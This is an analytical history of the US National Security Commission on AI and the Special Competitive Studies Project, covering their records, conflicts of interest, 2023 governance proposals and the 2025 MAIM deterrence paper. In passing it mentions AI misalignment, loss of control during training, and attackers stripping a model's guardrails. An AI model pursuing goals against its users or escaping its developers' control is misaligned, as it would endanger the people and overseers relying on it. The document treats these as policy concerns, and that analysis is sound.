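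The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. By then the commissioners had already agreed on their seven principles and sent Congress their first set of recommendations, so the ruling opened only their later work to the public. In the preface to its final report, NSCAI described itself as committed to transparency but did not mention that a judge had ordered the open meetings. It cited five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment.

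The commission may already have been moving that way, because it invited public comments on 29 May 2020, three days before the second ruling. Or it may have invited them because it expected to lose. The case ended in July 2021 with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees (EPIC, 2021).

### What the records revealed

The commission released records to EPIC in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. They include minutes and working papers from the closed working groups, drafts of the first report, and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. EPIC wrote that the commission had held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others before its interim report, without asking the public for its views. EPIC also found only one reference to AI's privacy risks in the first working-group papers released.

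The number of meetings is good evidence of companies' access. They could explain their problems to the commissioners in person for more than a year before the public could watch a meeting online. The single reference to privacy is weaker evidence, because the papers came from the first months of a two-year inquiry. In May 2020 the commission published advice on pandemic contact tracing that called for collecting as little data as possible and getting users' explicit consent.

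EPIC particularly publicized an internal report that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The phrase doesn't show that the commissioners favored mass surveillance, because the report has no named author, was describing China, and also called the consequences of China's methods "draconian". The commissioners condemned China's surveillance in their final report. A presentation on hiring, which held that filling a job quickly is "as important as making good decisions", came from an outside party, so it doesn't show what the commissioners thought either.

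EPIC was looking for evidence about privacy and civil rights, and its summaries contain little on how the commissioners discussed accidents or loss of control. In its comments before the final report, EPIC asked for binding legal limits on the use of AI and warned the commission not to "kick the can down the road". The commissioners recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, and a task force to consider legal restrictions. Public meetings let EPIC watch them make that decision but did not change it, and EPIC objected that they had proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact.

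### Investments and day jobs

The commissioners' outside jobs helped bring the commission under FACA and also led to the dispute over conflicts of interest. Catz, Jassy, Moore and Horvitz held senior posts at Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sold computing services that the government would need more of if it took the commission's advice.

Schmidt had wider interests. He remained a technical adviser to Google's parent company until 2020, and for much of his time at the commission he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. He was the leading investor in Rebellion Defense, a start-up founded in 2019 to sell AI systems to the Pentagon and reportedly worth $1 billion by September 2021. The commission urged the armed forces to buy AI faster, which could make companies like Rebellion more valuable.

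In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. CNBC also reported no indication that he had broken any ethics rule.

The ethics rules allow both statements to be true. The commissioners were "special government employees", a category for people who serve no more than 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs and investments. These employees report their finances to ethics officials in confidence, whereas the most senior full-time officials file reports that the public can request. They may not use their office for private gain or work on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, such as a contract or a rule aimed at a few companies. Advice to double the nation's research spending is generally too broad to count as a particular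 matter.

EPIC (2021) learned through its lawsuit that Schmidt's disclosure form was 38 pages long, when such forms usually run to a dozen pages at most. The commission withheld the contents, so ethics officials could compare his holdings with the recommendations but Congress and the public could not. The complaint about this secrecy seems the best-founded of those against Schmidt, since it doesn't depend on guessing his motives. A short public list of the commissioners' holdings in AI companies would have largely answered this complaint.

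When Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on SCSP's launch, Rigler said on the organization's behalf, "All potential conflicts of interest will be closely monitored by legal counsel." That is not very reassuring if she meant SCSP's own lawyers, because they would be monitoring Schmidt, whose family fund paid them. In the launch statement, Schmidt explained his public work by saying that federal research money had helped pay for his graduate studies in computer science and that he felt fortunate to be able to "start giving back".

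Another, more general defence is that Congress wanted advice from people who had built large AI systems, and in 2018 most such people worked for technology companies or owned shares in them. A commission without those ties would have known much less about its subject. This is a good reason to appoint people with conflicts of interest, but not to hide the conflicts.

### Did the money decide anything?

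*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that has been very critical of Schmidt, also reports that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, while he was leading the commission and warning about China. The group counts the investment among his ties to the Chinese AI industry. If so, it gave him a reason to be gentle with China, but the commission proposed to deny Chinese chipmakers the machines they needed. His American investments gave him a reason to be harsh. Someone with money on both sides will look self-interested whatever he recommends, so these holdings do little to explain his recommendations.

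The other accusation is that Schmidt and his proxies played a major part in shaping the CHIPS Act, which could benefit companies in his network of investments. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* draws on White House meeting records, lobbying disclosures and campaign finance data. Such records are good evidence that he had access to the people writing the law, but the chip subsidies had so much other support that they would probably have passed even if he had held no investments.

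In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. All four had ties to commissioners, but they were also the largest American cloud providers and would have been the obvious candidates even without the commission.

Better evidence would be a recommendation that made sense only as a favour to a commissioner's company, or an email asking for such a favour. EPIC had good reason to publicise an email like that, and its accounts of the 14 releases don't describe any. But the commission redacted some of the records, and people seldom put such requests in writing. EPIC did report that Schmidt's messages showed a close relationship with members of Congress.

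The final report was also unanimous, and most of the 15 commissioners had no known tie to the four companies, so it is unlikely that the companies forced through a proposal the others disliked. It is more plausible that they kept one out, because a group that works by consensus gives every member something close to a veto, and a proposal that someone quietly dropped leaves little trace. The commissioners did not recommend binding safety rules for the companies that develop AI. Objections from industry members could explain this, but so could Congress's instruction to advance AI for defence and the commissioners' belief that more general AI was decades away.

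Shared habits of thought are probably a better explanation than bribery or greed. Someone who has spent a career at Google or in the Pentagon is likely to think that American technology does good in the world and that delay is harmful, even if they own no shares. Their career might explain where those beliefs came from, but it is no basis for judging whether they are wrong. Former defence officials also had good professional reasons to worry about China.

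Schmidt's access grew after the commission closed. His venture funds and others in which he has a stake have invested in at least 57 AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, which summarizes another outlet's reporting. The article also reports that Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic initiative, indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office under President Biden. The payments might have given him influence over science policy, or they might only have funded experts the office could not otherwise afford.

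In June 2025 SCSP held an AI exposition in Washington. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who attended wrote that Schmidt was "a big part of bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together" that week. By then the developers of frontier models were selling to the government themselves. Anthropic announced models for national security customers the same week, and Meta had opened its Llama models to defence partners. SCSP was now bringing these developers together with agencies that might buy from them, so it had a reason to want the sales to go smoothly, regardless of what shares its chair owned.

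## How SCSP proposed to govern generative AI in 2023

SCSP made its main proposals for governing generative AI in *Governance of Generative AI*, a September 2023 memo to the president and Congress. It expected the technology to worsen disinformation, cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps to create new dangers such as misalignment. But it thought that regulation "rightly moves slowly" in the United States, because officials need to understand a technology before they write rules for it. It therefore wanted to rely mainly on existing regulators.

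### Five actions in order of urgency

SCSP put elections first because more than a billion people around the world would vote in the 2024 election cycle, just as fake images and voices were becoming very hard to tell from real ones. It wanted NIST to bring companies together to agree on a voluntary code of conduct for synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. It also wanted Congress to clarify the Federal Election Commission's power to regulate deepfakes and to choose a lead agency to warn voters about synthetic media. One of its election proposals would require online platforms to support a technical standard that identifies AI-generated content, which a federal body would enforce.

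Next, the White House would give regulators a method for finding the AI uses with the largest effects on society, good or bad, so they could concentrate on those.

The third action concerned foreign platforms, especially TikTok. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, was testing a chatbot in South-East Asia and building a language model. SCSP feared that a foreign government could use such a platform to collect data on American voters and influence them. It asked Congress to consider a narrow restriction on products like TikTok, to take effect at the start of 2024, along with a broader policy on platforms from "countries of concern".

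Fourth, SCSP proposed that Congress "over time consider" a central AI authority to handle problems that cut across sectors and fill gaps between regulators. Its last proposal was to set up an international forum on AI risk.

This order shows which problems SCSP thought would arrive soonest, so a low place does not mean that it thought a problem minor. The order wasn't entirely consistent, because the forum came last but had the earliest deadline. SCSP wanted it announced at the British government's AI safety summit, which was less than two months away.

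Most of the five measures have safety as their stated aim, but few would affect how a company builds a frontier model. The main exception is a proposal in the memo that Congress require companies to disclose information about commercial models and their training data.

### The case for regulating by sector

Behind the memo were four principles from SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, which came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT:

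1. Govern AI by its uses and outcomes, sector by sector.
2. Give existing regulators the skills and tools they need for AI.
3. Concentrate on uses with major consequences.
4. Strengthen governance outside regulation, such as voluntary standards, independent audits and journalism.

In 2022 SCSP wanted a framework for finding uses of AI that could cause "major harm". In 2023 it wanted one that would also find uses with major benefits, so that regulators could encourage them.

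SCSP proposed regulating AI by sector mainly because the risk depends on the use. If a language model invents a fact, the mistake is harmless in a birthday poem but could kill someone in a patient's drug record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already knew how medical devices fail and had begun writing rules for those that use machine learning. SCSP thought that a single central regulator for all industries would bring "a range of problems and inefficiencies".

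SCSP also worried about the cost of regulation, citing an estimate that a business might need as much as $400,000 just to set up the quality management system that the European Union's draft AI Act would require. The figure came from a study for the European Commission, but SCSP took it from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with an interest in making regulation look expensive.

SCSP favored rules partly because of competition. It called technology governance "the underappreciated factor in technology competition" and feared that, without an American model to copy, much of the world would adopt China's rules or overly restrictive ones. The commission had similarly argued that testing would help the government adopt AI faster.

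### A menu for an AI authority

SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) described what a central body might look like. The authority would set requirements for identifying high-consequence uses of AI, or help other agencies set them. It would also receive AI tools for review and either judge them itself or send them to the right regulator. SCSP considered three places to put it.

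| Location | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A new independent agency | Puts expertise in one place and can see across sectors | Costs the most to set up and could draw work away from expert regulators |
| An office in an existing body, such as the Commerce Department | Saves time and money and can use its host's powers | The host's older duties could narrow its work, and other agencies might not think it neutral |
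| An office in the Executive Office of the President | Stands on neutral ground and leaves the rules to sector regulators | Cannot regulate directly or make independent agencies follow its guidance |

SCSP also gave four options for staffing it. Permanent employees would have the fewest ties to industry, but they would be expensive and might fall behind a fast-moving field. Fellows on short terms from companies and universities would know the latest technology, but a fellow might review one company's secrets and then join a competitor. Part-time contractors would cost less but might not have enough time for difficult reviews. The last option was a federally funded research centre, which could keep its experts for longer and have fewer conflicts of interest, though it might not save money.

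SCSP called these options a menu and did not choose among them, but it leaned against a powerful central regulator. It began from the premise that the government should regulate AI by sector, and it listed it as a drawback if a new body would draw work away from sector regulators. It even counted a White House office's inability to regulate as an advantage, since that would push decisions back to those agencies.

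Others wanted a regulator that could refuse companies permission to develop AI models. A few days before SCSP published its longer September 2023 report, *Generative AI*, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would also need a licence. According to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, developers would have to manage risks and submit to audits. The executive director of CSET, the research centre that Matheny had founded, also told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software, according to CSET.

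A licence of this kind applies to the model itself, before anyone uses it. SCSP's authority would instead have reviewed particular tools, and companies might have been free not to submit them. SCSP worried that reviewers' conflicts of interest could discourage companies from submitting their tools, which would hardly matter if the law required them to.

Licensing also has serious drawbacks. A regulator would need a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, and in 2023 nobody had a very good one. The expense of licensing could also leave the market to a few large companies, which SCSP wanted to avoid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, considered licensing but started with less drastic steps. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that government should help create safety standards for development and release, including scrutiny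 by outside experts.

### How to rate a use of AI

In November 2023 SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published the method that the memo had promised regulators, SCSP's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023). A regulator can apply it when it foresees a new use of AI, when a company is developing or proposing one, or after an existing system has had a major effect on society. It has four steps:

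1. Check whether the use could have significant effects on matters such as health, safety or basic rights. If not, stop.
2. List the likely harms and benefits and rate each one.
3. Decide whether the use is highly consequential. If it is, the sector's regulator chooses what to do, which could mean encouraging the use, reducing its harms or banning it.
4. Review the decision from time to time, because the system or its surroundings may change.

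The framework has ten categories of harm, each with a matching category of benefit. They cover physical health, psychological health, access to opportunities, economic access, liberty, privacy, the environment, manipulation, effects on society, and how well organisations work. Under physical health, for example, the harms include medical misdiagnosis and the benefits include better access to care.

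For example, a chatbot built on a general language model might ask patients about their symptoms and tell them whether to go to hospital. It could tell someone having a heart attack to stay home, but it could also help people who live far from a doctor. The ratings below, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are invented to illustrate the method.

| Factor | What it measures | Harm: misdiagnosis | Benefit: access to care |
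|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How strongly it affects people | 5 | 3 |
| Scope | How widely it spreads | 3 | 4 |
| Distribution | For harms, how unequally it falls; for benefits, how fairly | 3 | 4 |
| Duration | How long it lasts | 4 | 3 |
| Probability | How likely it is | 2 | 4 |
| Frequency | How often people experience it | 2 | 5 |
| Lack of detectability | How likely people are to miss the problem until too late | 4 | Not rated |
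| Lack of optionality | How hard it is to opt out | 2 | Not rated |

The first four factors measure severity, or impact in the case of a benefit, and the rest measure likelihood. The regulator adds up the marks in each group, divides by the highest possible total, and multiplies the two results:

magnitude = (severity marks ÷ maximum) × (likelihood marks ÷ maximum).

The harm scores 15/20 × 10/20 = 0.375, and the benefit scores 14/20 × 9/10 = 0.63. The FDA might conclude that the chatbot is highly consequential and worth encouraging, provided it sends anyone with chest pain to a doctor. SCSP set no cut-off score. It suggested several ways to compare the numbers and left the choice to regulators, much as the commission had let officials decide how much confidence in a system was enough.

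SCSP warned that a 4 is not exactly twice as bad as a 2, but the formula adds and multiplies the marks as if it were. As a result, it can underrate rare disasters. Suppose a regulator rates the risk that a chatbot helps someone start a pandemic. Scale, scope and duration each get a 5, but distribution gets only a 1 because the disease strikes everyone. With 1 for probability, 1 for frequency, 4 for lack of detectability and 5 for lack of optionality, the score is 0.44, barely above the score for misdiagnosis. The marks stop at 5, so the score cannot reflect that a pandemic could kill vastly more people.

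Averaging can also hide a danger. SCSP suggested averaging the scores for the harms within each category, and its physical injury category lists five harms. If one harm scored 0.375 and the other four received the lowest possible score of 0.04, the average would be about 0.11. SCSP partly addressed this by letting regulators give some harms more weight and by saying a single harm could be enough to make a use highly consequential.

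These faults matter less in a filter than they would in a ranking, since a sensible regulator would look into both the misdiagnosis and the pandemic. The best feature of SCSP's framework may be that it asks regulators to record their reasons and keep a register of decisions open to public comment, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets. Johns Hopkins APL hoped the register would also show companies how regulators judge a use of AI.

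### A forum under the G20

SCSP's proposed Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR) would have worked on three problems: misuse of generative AI by criminals and terrorists, its most harmful effects on society (such as discrimination), and its use by one state against another (as in influence operations). Misuse includes one kind of severe harm, biological terrorism, but the list did not include loss of control over AI.

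The forum would sit under the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. SCSP wanted China to join so that countries would follow consistent rules. It also wanted to make it harder for China to gather other countries around rules of its own, even if the forum's members couldn't agree on anything.

Membership would extend to any country that was home to a company with a model that took more than a set number of calculations to train. SCSP gave no figure but named Falcon 40B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, as one that might qualify. By a common rule of thumb, training that model took about 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 400 times as many. SCSP seems to have wanted a low threshold so that countries with smaller AI industries would not set up a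 rival group.

The companies would also vote, with half as many votes in total as the governments. Each government would have at least one vote, and the number would depend on how many qualifying companies it had. Suppose that 20 countries and 12 companies joined, that eight of the companies were American, three Chinese and one Emirati, and that the companies shared their votes equally. The American government and companies would together have about 41% of the votes, and their Chinese counterparts about 15%. It is hard to see why China would accept that. It is also odd for a forum on AI risk to give a government more votes for getting another company over the threshold.

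SCSP preferred this forum to a treaty because it thought a treaty had little chance. American politicians were reluctant to ratify treaties and sceptical of international institutions, and the major powers did not trust one another. The forum would use "soft law", in which members agree on non-binding standards and each country's regulators apply them. Members would then review one another's regulators.

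SCSP borrowed peer review from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It expected companies and investors to avoid countries that did badly in the reviews, citing Pakistan's experience with the task force. The comparison is weaker than it looks because banks have to take extra care with customers in countries on the task force's list, which makes doing business there cost more. An AI company has no similar reason to avoid a country with lax safety rules, and might prefer to move there.

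### Dangers that arise before any use

Regulating uses of AI works well when the use has a recognisable purpose and an agency already oversees that kind of work. If a bank's software unfairly turns down loan applicants, a banking regulator can find the bank, demand its records and make it stop. Much of the everyday harm from AI probably comes from uses like this.

Terrorists, however, will not tell a regulator how they plan to use a model. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the company that builds it has the best chance to prevent that misuse, because it can test the model, add safeguards or decide not to release it. Other dangers can arise before the model is released. Someone could steal it, or the company could lose control of it during training or internal testing.

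Open models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse because the developer cannot take them back. SCSP recognised that America's enemies could use them, but expected the country to get "a clearer picture of the harms" as the models improved. That is a dangerous way to learn, because the harmful model would already be on people's computers.

The framework is poorly suited to these cases. SCSP designed it for whole systems, not their components, and a frontier model is often a component of many products. The framework does cover development, but its examples there are the effects on data workers and the environment. In the same month as SCSP's memo, United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) argued for overseeing general models during development as well as after release. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI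 Regulation in a Second Trump Term* later made a related criticism of a congressional task force that also favoured rules by sector, saying it had failed to address the problems language models pose across sectors.

SCSP would probably reply that nobody can judge a model's effects without knowing how people will use it. It wrote in the framework that harms and benefits are hard to classify without context. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) supports this, arguing that a general score for a model's fairness or toxicity can mean much less once the model is used for a particular task. The argument is persuasive for bias but much less so for biological weapons, because testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions without knowing which industry will buy it.

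SCSP could also point out that seven leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to make sure their models were safe before release. SCSP wrote in *Generative AI*, "We must not be paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk," but someone can want a safety test for the most powerful models without having that desire. SCSP had also noted in its own 2022 report that voluntary methods had traditionally not been enough for high-risk products such as aircraft electronics and medical devices, and a model that could help cause a pandemic is surely a high-risk product too.

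SCSP's best reply is that its central authority would fill such gaps, but it asked Congress only to consider that authority, and only over time.

### What governments took up by 2026

Congress followed SCSP's advice most closely on TikTok. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and let the president apply the same rule to other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. It combined the narrow restriction and the broader policy that SCSP had wanted. But its deadline fell in January 2025, after the election, and President Trump put off enforcing the law. Members of both parties had wanted to restrict TikTok for years, so SCSP probably had little to do with the law.

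In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on deceptive AI content in elections, though they did so at a security conference in Munich and not through NIST. Congress did not choose a lead agency before the election that November.

By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact, according to the Atlantic Council. This sorting resembles SCSP's third principle, but it covers AI that the government itself uses, not products that it regulates, and it is not evidence that agencies adopted SCSP's scoring method.

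The British summit produced a declaration that China signed, but no forum under the G20. In February 2026, the United Nations appointed a scientific panel on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the panel's designers wanted it free from undue influence by governments and companies. SCSP's forum, by contrast, would have had governments and companies write the standards.

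A proposal that nobody adopts is fairly weak evidence of how much an organization cared about it, because the organization risks little by recommending it. Whether it repeats the proposal later is more revealing. SCSP's *AI Governance* (2025), a memo to the president from that January, kept the idea of concentrating on high-consequence uses but left out the central authority and the international forum. It asked for "a minimalist regulatory approach", faster permits for the power plants and grid upgrades that AI needs, and resistance to foreign rules that put extra burdens on American companies. Its clearest new safety measure was an official to protect children online, who would work with companies on voluntary rules.

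SCSP may have expected the new administration to reject the other proposals. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) observed that President Trump's officials seemed to be moving away from international governance of AI. That could explain why SCSP left out the forum, but a think tank can argue for an unpopular idea it considers important enough. In 2025 SCSP chose not to argue for either of the two bodies that might have overseen the developers of frontier models.

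## What the network's leaders told Congress and the public from 2023 to 2026

From 2023 on, Schmidt warned of catastrophe in public more readily than SCSP did in print. He asked Congress mostly for money, talent and faster adoption of AI. A warning is fairly weak evidence of a speaker's priorities, because it commits nobody to anything and the speaker can tailor it to the audience. Requests are better evidence, and so are answers to open questions, because the speaker chooses the subject and has less time to prepare.

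### The House hearing of March 2023

On 8 March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Schmidt appeared before a House subcommittee on technology as SCSP's chair. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2023) made three requests: that online platforms be able to trace where their content came from, know who their users are, and publish the algorithms that choose what people see. These are safety measures against misuse, chiefly disinformation, and would not affect how a company builds or tests a model.

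ChatGPT wrote about half of that document. Schmidt had asked it for an opening statement in his voice, and he included the result in italics. The italicized text includes calls for "appropriate regulation and oversight" and for systems that stay safe when something unexpected happens. Schmidt's own half contains neither, so anyone quoting the testimony on regulation should check which half the words come from.

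The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023) records Schmidt's spoken testimony. He told members that China was "my primary focus", that "we need to win", and that he viewed the contest as "a national emergency". The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked how to make AI safe without stifling innovation. Schmidt replied that people wrongly pictured the Terminator films. He thought America should fund basic research and let its companies compete, and that Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse".

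In answer to other questions, Schmidt said that AI could help people make "lots of bad viruses", and predicted that terrorists would use the technology because a trained model can run on a laptop. He imagined a war in which North Korea attacks the United States and China stops it, all within a millisecond. He could not see how to build weapons and defences reliable enough for a war that moves faster than people can think. He called this "the ultimate threat of this technology" and said he had no good solution.

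He also worried about a "misalignment of interests", in which a computer has learned to pursue one outcome while its user wants another. That is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment. SCSP's *Generative AI*, published six months later, used the word more narrowly, for output that differs from what the user meant.

Schmidt's requests did not follow from these fears. When Representative Stephen Lynch asked how far Congress had got with the commission's advice, Schmidt said the "largest omission" was a civilian academy to train technologists for government. Its graduates might be useful, but they would still face the unsolved problem of the millisecond war.

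### A pause, and two meanings of "existential"

Two weeks after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Schmidt opposed it because "it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. In the same interview, he said concerns about AI "could be understated" because larger models were behaving in ways nobody understood. He feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. But he wanted the industry to write its own guardrails, because so few officials understood AI that the government's response would be "clumsy".

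Voluntary rules tend to fail in a race to the bottom, because each company fears that the others will ignore them. The point about China is stronger, but its strength depends on the size of the American lead. A six-month pause that China ignored would shorten that lead by about six months, which matters more if America is one year ahead than if it is three. Schmidt gave no estimate of the lead in the interview, though he had told the House that America was "not that far ahead".

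In late May he went further at a Wall Street Journal event for chief executives in London. NDTV quoted him: "My concern with AI is actually existential." By this he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He expected AI to be able "reasonably soon" to find unknown flaws in software or discover new kinds of biology. NDTV reported that he called for regulation, but Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) says he offered no solution and called the matter "a broader question for society".

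Schmidt was more precise in June, on a panel with Representative Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Bajraktari was one of the moderators. According to FDD's transcript, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), Schmidt defined an extreme risk as the ability to harm more than 10,000 people, a number he admitted was arbitrary, and an existential risk as one that would kill everyone. By these definitions, much of what he had called existential in May was only extreme. He said that he had chosen to work on both kinds of risk and that AI did not yet pose either.

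Schmidt wanted one safety problem, theft, solved "very fast". Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers, and within 48 hours the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had leaked online. Otherwise he advised Congress not to regulate until it had a clearer target. When a reporter asked about an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, Schmidt called it "a pretty big jump" to have inspectors reading companies' code, but said it might be necessary. He also thought China might have the same list of extreme risks as the United States, and wondered who had the authority to ask. He was more open to intrusive oversight than SCSP was that September, when it proposed an international forum with no inspectors.

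Before any of these subjects came up, Bajraktari had asked where the commission had succeeded and where it had fallen short. Schmidt named talent, immigration reform and the government's inability to buy software among the shortcomings. Lynch had asked him much the same open question in March, and he did not mention testing, reliability or the control of powerful models in either answer. These answers are probably the best evidence of his priorities in the 2023 statements, because neither question steered him towards competitiveness.

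Schmidt was less reliable on the commission's record. In March he told the House that about half of its recommendations had passed into law or policy, and in June he said "something like two-thirds" of its draft legislation had become law. The two figures count different things, but both are far above the later estimate of 20%. He did not explain how he reached either. The friendly setting in June made him candid about influence. He described former staff who joined the government as "your emissaries" and compared them to people a supplier places inside a customer's company.

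### Two statements to the Senate

That autumn, senators held a series of private forums on AI and published the participants' statements. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, submitted in October 2023, listed what America needed under five headings: funding, tools, people, organisation and governance. It began with the commission's $32 billion for non-defence research, then called for the shared research computers, more visas for skilled workers, and the White House technology council that the commission had proposed in 2021.

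Bajraktari addressed governance last, repeating SCSP's advice to rely on existing regulators for now and perhaps create a central authority later. He left out the measures on election deepfakes and the international forum that SCSP had proposed a month earlier, and did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The session's focus on innovation partly explains these omissions, but a think tank making a single statement to the Senate will usually include what it most wants.

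Schmidt wrote about danger at much greater length the following month in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, written for a forum on national security. He called the spread of cheap, powerful models "a large-scale proliferation problem". He explained that companies trained a model first and added guardrails afterwards, and that a skilled attacker could apparently remove them. Some dangers, he argued, were so serious that even the tests for them should stay secret. He therefore proposed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model crossed one, he wrote, "then we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability".

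This threshold was the network's most direct proposal for frontier models in 2023. It would apply to what a model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it, so it could catch dangers that SCSP's rules for particular uses would miss. But Schmidt did not say which capabilities would count, who would do the stopping, or whether the law would require it.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Schmidt's objection that a pause would benefit China. Stopping at a threshold is a pause too, and China would benefit in the same way if it did not stop. Schmidt could answer that a pause triggered by evidence of danger is worth more than one triggered by a date. That is a good answer, but he would have to accept that a benefit to China is not always a decisive objection.

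He estimated that cheaper models, often free to download and some made by companies he had invested in, trailed the frontier by 18 months to two years. By that estimate, if a developer locked away a frontier model that had crossed a threshold, other companies would offer the same capability within two years. Stopping would be useful only if the government used that time to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or repairing software.

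Schmidt did not ask for such preparations. His firm requests were for the $32 billion and for faster military adoption of AI. He thought America could lose its military advantage within a decade without that faster adoption. The funding request got furthest, with the Senate AI Working Group endorsing it in May 2024. Schmidt did not expect governments to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but he thought they would probably accept a rule requiring meaningful human control.

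### Speech, print and the other commissioners

SCSP's September 2023 memo listed biological threats and misalignment among the dangers, but it contained nothing like Schmidt's talk of mass death. SCSP put its account of government policy under the heading "Acting While Learning", and argued that a democratic model of governance would "shape the future geopolitical order" if other countries copied it. The memo was more useful to Congress than Schmidt's spoken remarks because it proposed measures that Congress could vote on, such as making companies disclose information about their models and training data.

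One explanation is that a report's many contributors tend to cut one another's strongest sentences. Another is that vivid warnings attract press coverage. Schmidt could have been sincere in either case, and he kept giving such warnings for years to audiences that wanted quite different things from him.

Two other former commissioners took positions closer to those of AI safety researchers. Matheny, by then the head of RAND, testified at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He too wanted America to keep its lead, but he also recommended federal research on testing AI systems for safety before release and on controls built into chips that could stop people from training large models without safeguards. Those recommendations follow from a fear of what a frontier model might do. Horvitz signed the one-sentence statement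 that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The network's leaders therefore took different positions on severe harm. Matheny, the commissioner with a background in existential risk, proposed measures for models during training and before release, while SCSP mostly proposed measures for how models were used. SCSP's next large report, *Vision for Competitiveness*, came out in May 2024, subtitled "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory".

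### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper addresses how states should handle AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025). It proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors) and competitiveness (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*).

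The part about deterrence attracted the most argument. The authors called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Its rivals could not accept either outcome.
2. The rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than let it succeed. As Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or even bomb the computers and the power plants that supply them.
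3. Since every state can foresee this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence alone.

A simple inequality, which is not from the paper, shows what the argument needs. Let *q* be the chance, in a rival's eyes, that the project will succeed, and *L* the loss the rival would then suffer. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

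*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *s* is one half. The rival should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of success. If the developer then spreads its computers over many hidden sites, *s* might fall to one tenth. The rival would then only break even by attacking a project that was certain to succeed, so its threat no longer deters the developer.

The main objection to MAIM is that it could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. The nuclear doctrine has a state retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to strike first, based on a guess about *q*, and a large data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one training a better chatbot. The state bombs a harmless project if its guess is too high and acts too late if its guess is too low. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a post on an online forum, makes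 the related complaint that the paper's list of methods, which includes blackmail and attacks on power plants, sounds like a "Hot War", while the paper dismisses a moratorium on AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

Schmidt's co-author Hendrycks answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They wrote that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, but that governments could adopt measures to make the resulting standoff more stable.

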